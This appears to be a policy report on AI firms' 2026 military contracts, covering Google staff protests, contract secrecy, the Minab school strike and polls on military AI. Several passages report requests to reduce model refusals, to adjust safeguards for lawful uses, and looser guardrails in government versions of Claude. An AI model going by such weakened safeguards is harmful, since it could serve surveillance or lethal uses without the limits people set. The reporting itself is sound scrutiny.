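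Other groups had broader aims. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes a letter from unions and campaign groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, who also wanted their employers to disclose contracts with immigration agencies. Fortune (2026) reports that staff at Google and OpenAI signed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

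By April, Google employees had gone beyond asking for two limits in a contract. More than 600, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that they argued Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by rejecting "any classified workloads". They had good reason to ask for more than limits, because on a classified network Google's staff could not check whether the military kept to them.

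Google signed anyway, late that month, and accepted the "any lawful purpose" term. According to the agreement, the technology is "not intended for" mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without proper human control, and the Pentagon "should not" use it in those ways. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google to adjust or remove technical safeguards in the model if they stop the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, judged the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military, but according to one DeepMind researcher, it never clearly told them about the deal.

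Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, describes trying a different approach in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He believed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because its AI work depended on a few nearly irreplaceable people. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Within a day or two, Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division for an appeal asking Dean to intervene. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* cites a New York Times report that a letter to Dean had more than 100 signatories at that point.

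Dean did sign the brief in support of Anthropic, which was unusual for such a senior executive. According to a New York Times article that Turner quotes, the brief reminded Pentagon officials that Google had pulled out in 2018 and added to their doubts about relying on the company. They worried that it might agree and then pull out again. Turner thinks this helped slow the negotiations. If so, the protests affected the relationship by making the government trust Google less, not by winning anything for the employees. The effect did not last, since Google and the Pentagon reached an agreement about two months after OpenAI did.

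Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, including a seven-member review body with two seats for the cloud division, a ten-day cap on delays and a yearly report to AI staff on any decision to override the body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it, but Turner had received no assessment when Google signed. He infers from the deal's weak terms that Dean never threatened to quit. Turner is an interested witness and could not see most of the negotiation. If he is right, though, nobody tested his theory that one irreplaceable person could stop the deal.

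Several people left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported the resignation in June of René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. In *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he explains that, as a European, he expected the Pentagon to use Google's AI "directly against me and mine". Dean left by early August, although Pichai had tried to keep him. Turner, who had also left by then, notes that no public information ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

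Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori, a research engineer in London, had stopped work the day after the April deal by combining sick leave and holiday, and that she also objected to Project Nimbus. The BBC's report, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes, mentions others who had left or were about to. None of the departures is known to have changed the agreement.

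### How many employees protested?

Protest letters at Google drew fewer signatures in 2026 than in 2018, and the share of the workforce that signed fell much further because the company had grown. More than 4,000 people signed the Maven letter in 2018, and about 1,000 had signed the letter against classified work by early May 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025.

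- 2018: 4,000 ÷ 85,000 = 4.7 per cent
- 2026: 1,000 ÷ 190,000 = 0.5 per cent

The share of employees who signed in 2026 was therefore about one-ninth of the 2018 share. To match 2018, the organisers would have needed almost 9,000 signatures. The comparison is rough, because Alphabet's total includes people outside Google and the Maven letter had circulated for longer, but no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap.

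At DeepMind, however, objection seems to have been about as common as it was across Google in 2018. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* put the 200 signatories of the 2024 letter at about 5 per cent of the laboratory's staff, which implies a staff of about 4,000. The 250 people who signed Turner's petition would be about 6 per cent of a staff that size. The true share is probably lower, since some signatories worked in Google's research division and DeepMind has probably grown.

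The share of DeepMind's staff who signed may matter more because the laboratory builds Gemini, the product the Pentagon is buying. An engineer who works on maps or advertising can embarrass the company by signing a letter but, unlike DeepMind's researchers, has no work to withhold from the military model. However, 5 per cent of the laboratory is a threat only if the signatories would stop work and include people whose absence would delay a release, neither of which can be judged from the signatures alone.

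### Why employees had less leverage in 2026

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened them, and that automation was making it harder to organise. Fear of losing a job may well explain why so few people outside DeepMind signed. Mayrhofer said he could resign because he was a tenured academic who did not depend on Google's salary. This fear is a weaker explanation for the researchers whom AI companies still compete to hire. But a current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people starting their careers could replace those who left. Belfield expected a larger supply of talent to have this effect.

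Google also made it harder for staff to organise. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterwards. Employees had first learned about Maven from such a list. In 2026 some staff had heard of neither the letter nor the deal. Even so, Turner used an internal discussion channel at DeepMind to find potential signatories, and hundreds of people signed letters outside the company's systems. The restrictions probably reduced the number of protesters more than they changed management's decision.

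People who speak publicly take a further risk. Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and policies against retaliation, but in 2024 it had dismissed employees over office protests against Nimbus.

Willing competitors do not by themselves explain much about whether a protest succeeds. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Google was one of eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement on classified networks, and that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms before it. Google's managers could argue that refusing would change nothing, but they gave way to employees in 2018 even though Amazon and Microsoft were already working on Maven and the same argument was available.

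Contract size explains Nimbus better than it explains the Pentagon agreement. Nimbus is worth far more than Maven was, but the prototype contract Google won from the Pentagon in 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The prospect of further business was not new either, since managers in 2018 expected Maven to lead to far more. The difference seems to be that Google now wants to be a major military supplier. It had removed its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Turner cites reports that it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work.

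The threat of government retaliation was new. In 2018 officials criticised Google, but in 2026 they threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic and then labelled it a supply chain risk. Google's managers could expect similar treatment if they refused, and the company also faced antitrust cases from the Justice Department. IBTimes UK's *Google Employees Sign Petition Urging CEO to Reject AI Deal* (2026) lists Anthropic's treatment among the employees' concerns. The government's threats therefore helped to provoke the protest, but they also made it riskier for Google to give in to it.

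The government's threats probably mattered more to the outcome than layoffs or closed mailing lists, which affected how many people signed. But the threats can't fully explain Google's decision, because it was already moving towards military work before they were made. A useful test of their effect would be a company that wanted to refuse, had a united staff and still gave in to the government. Google in 2026 is not such a case, because its management wanted the deal.

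### Ending contracts and changing their terms

The clearest cases of employees ending or preventing a sale date from 2018. Besides letting Maven lapse, Google withdrew that October from the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Belfield lists this withdrawal among the results of employee organising, although Google also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required. Turner acknowledges that Google more recently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, but he does not claim that protest caused this. The decision does suggest that the company still refuses some work when the military purpose is obvious from the start.

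General-purpose models make that kind of refusal harder. With a drone contract, reviewers can look at what the customer wants to build. Under an "any lawful use" agreement, they approve access before anyone has chosen a use, and nobody has to consult them again. Employees who want a say therefore have to influence the terms of the agreement. Such efforts have a slightly better record, since Microsoft enforced an existing limit on the surveillance of civilians and OpenAI added wording on it. Neither company stopped selling to the military, so a state affected by such changes loses a particular use rather than the supplier.

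DeepMind's staff in London are now trying to gain a permanent say through a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the laboratory voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Only existing members voted, though the union would represent roughly 1,000 staff. The workers want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore its 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The union said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which people stop work on products such as Gemini.

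Talks with Google did not lead to union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes. The unions asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. A union official said management had treated the request as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google separately agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law.

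*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 people. They hoped that more than half would take part. A victory would fix the organisational weakness that Belfield identified, but it would not give staff a veto over military sales. When British law compels an employer to recognise a union in this way, the employer is obliged to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to cover more. The right to refuse military projects would still depend on Google's consent, or on enough of the people who build Gemini being willing to strike for it.

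## What is kept secret about military AI work, and how does it come out?

The public knows that the Pentagon uses frontier models, but seldom what for, on what terms or with what results. The government classifies the uses, companies claim commercial secrecy for product details, and the contracts the Pentagon prefers for this work leave few public records. Most disclosures have come from a lawsuit, anonymous officials or a public quarrel between the government and a supplier. The government and its suppliers also keep things from each other. A supplier often can't see how the military uses its model, and the government learns about unreleased models largely from what their makers choose to tell it.

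### Who controls each layer of secrecy

Only government officials can classify information. They can do so if they expect its release to damage national security, and then it may be seen only by people with a security clearance and a need to know. A supplier such as Google would need the government's permission to tell all its staff what Gemini does on a secret network, and an employee who told colleagues without permission could go to prison.

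The government and its suppliers share control of commercial secrets. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but an agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information as well as classified material. The Supreme Court widened the business exemption in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies if the company keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. Agencies usually have to consult the company before releasing such material, so it can object. A separate statute also lets the Pentagon withhold for five years the proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence to win prototype agreements.

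These exemptions can leave very little to read. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a request about work for which the Air Force Research Laboratory had paid a generative AI company more than $100,000. The reply included whole pages of redactions. Some requesters sue. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) asks for records on how the National Security Agency (NSA) uses AI and how this affects Americans' rights.

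The government also decides which contracts appear in public databases. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the federal spending site, USASpending.gov, does not have to list "other transactions", the legal form of the Pentagon's prototype agreements. Journalists used a second database to find military AI contracts, but the administration has been ending anonymous access to it. Since late February 2026, the database's main website has sent visitors to another site that requires a government login.

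Poulson's main example is a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provided "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. He found no discussion of it except a LinkedIn post. The contract had paid out about 75 per cent more than the $2 million the Pentagon had so far committed under OpenAI's better-known prototype agreement, which press reports usually value at its $200 million ceiling. It was active on 2 March, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. The contract did not contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command is a separate organisation. But Paul Nakasone, a general who used to run both Cyber Command and the NSA, now sits on OpenAI's board, and readers of the announcement would probably have wanted to know about the contract.

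Records can also disappear after publication. In *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, Poulson reports that the government deleted the entries for roughly $200 million of AI surveillance contracts. The largest was a $142 million contract with ECS Federal for drone and satellite surveillance, part of Project Maven under the codename "Pavement". A defence official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules to justify the deletions. Some remaining entries are false. A security researcher added two fictitious $1 subcontracts for OpenAI to official databases, reported the flaw, and could still see the entries months later.

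These gaps in the record matter more as the sums grow. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year. An expert told the magazine that other transaction agreements are a perfect way to arrange "sweetheart deals". An outsider can't easily tell an efficient award from a favour if the price, the competition and the work are all missing from the record.

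Integrators hide suppliers more simply, because the contract record names the company that signed with the government. Google worked on Maven through ECS Federal, so a search for Google would not have turned up that work. Claude likewise entered classified work through Palantir. The integrator also decides much of what its subcontractors may announce. That may suit a subcontractor, as it suited Google, whose managers tried to keep AI out of the publicity about Maven.

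Companies use confidentiality agreements to control what their staff may say. These agreements cover most technical and commercial details, and some include a lifelong ban on criticism, as Sofia Liguori described at Google DeepMind. Federal law protects an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. That protection is little help to employees who object to lawful work, as most of the protesters at Google and OpenAI did.

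Companies also limit which employees know about military work, partly because classification requires it. In a statement defending its February 2026 agreement, OpenAI listed keeping "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop" as one of its safeguards. Those employees may see uses of the model that most of its builders cannot. The magazine Reason cites a report in The Verge that government versions of Claude have looser guardrails, and adds that Anthropic has not disclosed the modified "constitutions", the documents that set out how those versions should behave. Anthropic's ordinary staff may therefore not know how the military version would answer a given request, even if they know the public one well.

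### What the Pentagon's contracts show

The fullest public account of these arrangements comes from more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The site's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the papers, which include the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments to them.

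They show that the Pentagon was buying advice as well as software. All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the companies could receive test datasets built around military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies were to comment on the department's AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to inform the Pentagon about the AI tactics of America's adversaries and lead seminars on responsible AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

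Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this was apparently the first explicit account of how far the laboratories and the Pentagon work together. She thinks it casts doubt on the companies' limits, since they had agreed to help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems" before they announced red lines on autonomous weapons. But that term can also cover supply drones and mine-clearing robots, which a company could work on without breaking a rule against weapons that choose their own targets.

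A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covers the company's move onto classified networks. OpenAI was to place engineers with the military to help government employees use the system, and the Pentagon could send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. It also redacted the descriptions of products added to the agreements as the work expanded, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

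The papers for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is weak evidence that the two companies accepted less oversight, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks. A fair comparison with OpenAI's documents would use those agreements.

The most disputed passage concerns a model's refusals, which can limit a military user even if the contract does not. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause calling for a version with "minimal refusal rates" in a document labelled as the third amendment to OpenAI's agreement. According to a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, OpenAI accepted the amendment that day.

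OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. The later version is fully redacted, so outsiders can't check who is right.

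OpenAI's denial is specific, and an agency could easily release the wrong file. But even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon did ask for such a model. This is useful to know because the public argument had mostly been about what contracts should permit. If a model were trained to refuse very little, the supplier's remaining limits would depend almost entirely on the contract and the people enforcing it.

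### Did Anthropic know how the military used Claude?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The school stood on a block that also contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In June, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had been used in the strike. He answered that "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

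There is good reason to believe him. American forces in the region used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, on classified networks. Any record of what officers asked and what the model answered would be on those networks, which Amodei says Anthropic cannot access. Palantir or the officers themselves also decide which tasks Claude gets. Claude is only one part of Maven, so even with a full record of its answers, an investigator would still have to find out which output the officers relied on.

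Press accounts differ on how the military uses Claude. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) says Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. All three accounts could be partly right if different units used Claude differently.

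Amodei also said that the strike had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web rightly objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He was probably relying on his understanding of military procedure, which gave him reason to expect that a human had made the decision but did not establish it for this strike. The pace of the campaign makes that expectation less reassuring. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each decision may have taken much longer, because many officers were working at once. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about military AI, told Bloomberg that at such speeds human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

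Most of what the public knows about the strike came from anonymous sources. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen of them in the United States and Israel. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had apparently found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for failing to keep the intelligence current. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, from the French site Developpez.com, summarises a later Bloomberg report. Bloomberg reported that the investigators had concluded that faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on Maven all contributed, and that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the strike was American.

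The last two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because relying too much on a machine is a human mistake. But neither shows what Claude itself did. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October and that AI's role remained unresolved, although Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, the retired general in the headline, was stating a belief about the final decision.

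This kind of ignorance is a practical problem for the military, because engineers improve a product by studying its failures, and Anthropic can't study failures it never sees. OpenAI's arrangement may work better here, because engineers who sit with the users can spot and correct errors. But it does less to inform the company as a whole. An engineer who learned that the model had contributed to a disaster could tell only colleagues with the right clearance, who might not include the executives who decide whether to renew the contract.

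The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, argues in a March 2026 report that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to assess many military AI systems and monitor their performance, because the systems are proprietary. The department is also not open about what it does check. When DefenseScoop asked whether officials had tested the four companies' models for safety before making the 2025 awards, the Pentagon's AI office mostly described what the awards were for.

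### What companies tell the government about unreleased models

A company usually has a working model for some time before releasing it. During that time its staff know more than any government about what the model can do, including whether it could help an enemy break into military computers. A defence ministry that learns this only at release has little time to prepare.

The 2025 agreements were partly an attempt to deal with this. Under them, the four companies were to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers of coming models and thinking up ways to misuse them. The stated purpose, quoted by The Intercept, was to help the Pentagon understand the next models and "avoid strategic surprise". The quoted passages provide for briefings and projections but don't oblige a company to reveal a particular model by a particular date, so much depends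 on what the company decides to include.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to relying on the companies at all. She told The Intercept that their forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race, and that she would prefer independent assessments. The companies do have a conflict of interest, since a supplier that warns of a dangerous new capability is often also selling the defence against it. The Pentagon can reduce the problem by comparing what rival companies tell it. This would expose an exaggeration by one company, but not a claim that benefits them all, such as that of an arms race.

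Legal duties to disclose are narrower than the contracts in some ways but firmer in others. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models above a very high computing threshold to report the training and their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, including models not released to the public. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the government may know about risks that the public doesn't. In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross a computing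 threshold, and this notice can come before the model's release.

None of these rules was written for defence. The California reports go to a state office with no military role, and the European duty gives the Pentagon no information. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the American government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Such access is more useful than a briefing because government testers can try the models themselves. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and may be more inclined to do so after a dispute with another part of the government.

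### Should the terms of military AI contracts be public?

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects operations. An enemy who had known that Maven's algorithms had trouble with snow, for instance, could have exploited it. An enemy could also exploit knowledge of which sensors feed a system or how it ranks targets. Secrecy can also spare a company trouble with its staff. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, even though the deployment was for unclassified work. A company that could keep such a deal quiet might sign sooner, and the military would then get the model sooner.

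Most contract terms, however, reveal little about operations. If the Pentagon published a clause forbidding domestic surveillance, a foreign army would learn almost nothing about how American forces fight. Secrecy also prevents protest only temporarily, as Google found with Maven. In 2026 it may have reduced the number of protesters at Google, but management wanted the classified agreement anyway, so the Pentagon probably gained nothing from the secrecy.

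Critics say secrecy makes the companies' promises impossible to verify. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Readers have to take this on trust, since OpenAI has published only extracts and the government redacted the oversight section. The exact wording could matter a great deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that if a contract simply allows all legal uses, the company might breach it by building safeguards that refuse a legal request. On that reading, the company could rely on such safeguards only if another clause permitted them, and only someone with the full text can check whether one does. A reply to *mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending OpenAI's safeguards, made a similar point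 and put more weight on involving an outside party, or at least a large number of employees, than on arguing over individual clauses.

Secrecy is a larger problem because these contracts set rules in place of legislation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Citizens cannot read a redacted contract amendment or vote against the people who agreed to it, as they can with a statute.

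Secrecy also encourages leaks, which produce partial accounts from people with something to protect. After the Minab strike, some sources blamed the analysts and others blamed the software, and the Pentagon published nothing that would show which was right. Anthropic could not clear itself even if Claude had nothing to do with the strike. The company's break with the Pentagon is a poorer example of the harm secrecy does, because both sides had read the terms they fell out over and argued much of it in public. Arguing in public may have made it harder for either to back down.

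Congressional committees, inspectors general and cleared outside auditors can all read classified contracts, so defenders of secrecy can argue that these people could confirm a company's claims without publishing the text. That would meet most of the objection if it happened. But Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking for the text of the May agreements in July 2026.

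## Do AI specialists and the public accept military work by AI companies?

Most AI specialists who have answered surveys accept some kinds of military work, and most object to AI that kills without human control. The American public makes a similar distinction, and in early 2026 more people sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon in their dispute over limits on military use. But the main surveys of specialists date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and two of them had very low response rates, so they are better evidence of what specialists object to than of how many object today.

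### Which military tasks specialists accept

In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) tested whether AI engineers in general were hostile to the Pentagon, as many commentators had assumed after the Maven protest. They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and 160 replied. Asked how they generally felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, about 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

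The answers depended heavily on the task. In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent for augmented reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. The 42 per cent represents only eight people out of 19, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20 to 65 per cent. But when the researchers combined similar contracts, the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant. A weapon might have put off more people than a headset, which is a fairly mild example of battlefield technology.

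Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) did ask about weapons in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their 524 respondents had published at leading machine-learning conferences and were a more academic group than CSET's. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military applications, especially logistics.

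In a survey published in 2022, the research organisation RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. They worked at three large Silicon Valley companies or at defence contractors, or had graduated from leading computer science departments. According to CSET, 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but the engineers were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of uses that included auditing payments, helping after natural disasters and planning battlefield supplies. iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* reports that about a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses generally. Nearly 90 per cent of the engineers thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to Executive Gov.

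All three groups objected most to lethal uses and least to support work. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single percentage, because the people who responded may differ from those who did not. CSET's response rate was 4 per cent by its original count, and RAND's was 1.1 per cent.

### Does it matter who is asking?

The sponsor of a survey could affect who responds. RAND told engineers in its invitation that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was paying for the study. People who distrusted the Pentagon might have deleted the email, or they might have welcomed a chance to complain. Aiken and colleagues left national security out of some of their invitations, with no discernible effect on the response rate. That suggests the subject was not the main reason most people didn't respond, though their views could still differ from those of the people who did.

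Specialists also view some institutions more favourably than others. In the CSET survey, most had a favourable view of the National Science Foundation and of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They viewed the National Security Agency less favourably, and the Department of Homeland Security least favourably. More than three-quarters trusted their own employer and academia to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the American military. The researchers in Zhang's survey also had little trust in national militaries. By contrast, the American public ranked the military just behind university researchers in a 2018 survey that Aiken and colleagues cite.

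People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them. Experience may have reassured them, or people who already liked the military may have been more likely to take such jobs. In an article about the survey, CSET noted that only 27 per cent of respondents had worked directly on a Pentagon project, and argued that the mystery around many of these projects feeds suspicion. If so, secrecy that helps a company avoid a dispute with its staff may also make them more suspicious. Publishing principles is probably not enough to overcome that suspicion. Two-thirds of respondents had never heard of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted a few months earlier, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work on its projects.

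Newer surveys have mostly asked people who don't develop AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, who are the likely users of military AI.

### Do ethical objections keep companies away from the Pentagon?

Bowne asked managers at AI firms similar questions, and about 110 answered. About 76 per cent agreed at least somewhat that their company trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. Sixty-five per cent were comfortable with lethal use of their own product, 25 per cent were neutral and 11 per cent were uncomfortable. Few expected a defence contract to damage their company's image.

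They were much less happy with the purchasing process. Some 88 per cent said competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than competing for a commercial one, and 79 per cent said carrying out a Pentagon contract cost more. Bowne concluded that ethical concerns affect a firm's decision less than the difficulty and cost of the work do.

That is plausible for most firms, but the percentages don't prove it. A company can find the paperwork very frustrating and still bid, while one that firmly objects to weapons may never consider it. Firms that object to weapons may also have been less willing to answer a survey by Bowne, who was serving in the American military. Managers' answers also may not reflect their engineers' views.

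Later events partly fit his conclusion. In 2025 the Pentagon offered four frontier companies the flexible type of contract he recommends, and all four signed. Procurement rules may therefore have been the larger obstacle to recruiting companies. But the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, a dispute that simpler procurement rules could not have resolved.

### What the public will accept

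In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analyse a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. In January 2026, the month before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. In every country they rated non-lethal uses, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, higher than lethal ones. They gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89).

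The best predictor of support was a general belief that AI benefits society. Moral opposition to autonomous killing hardly affected people's views of the six uses taken together, though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. So the public's acceptance of military AI may depend partly on its experience of civilian AI. If so, distrust of AI in general could weaken support for the Pentagon's use of it. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 73 per cent did not trust it to make ethical decisions.

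People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind other countries that are developing the same technology. A 2025 Gallup poll of Americans is consistent with this. It found 48 per cent against developing autonomous weapons and 39 per cent in favour, but support rose to 53 per cent if other countries developed them first. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten.

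Poll results also depend on the options offered. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults commissioned by the think tank ITIF and conducted on 25 February 2026. Only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but another 49 per cent chose to research them without deploying them. In the same survey, 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Rocco's *New Poll* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75 per cent, from a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

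Support for AI targeting also seems to depend on how the question describes it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans opposed the military's use of AI to select targets. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) cited the military's statement that it had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and more people supported this than opposed it. The polls had different samples and dates, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But a question that repeats the military's account of its success probably makes the technology sound more useful than an abstract question.

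### Whose side did Americans take in the Anthropic dispute?

ITIF's survey was one of several polls that asked about the dispute in different ways. For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, released another poll the same month.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | May companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
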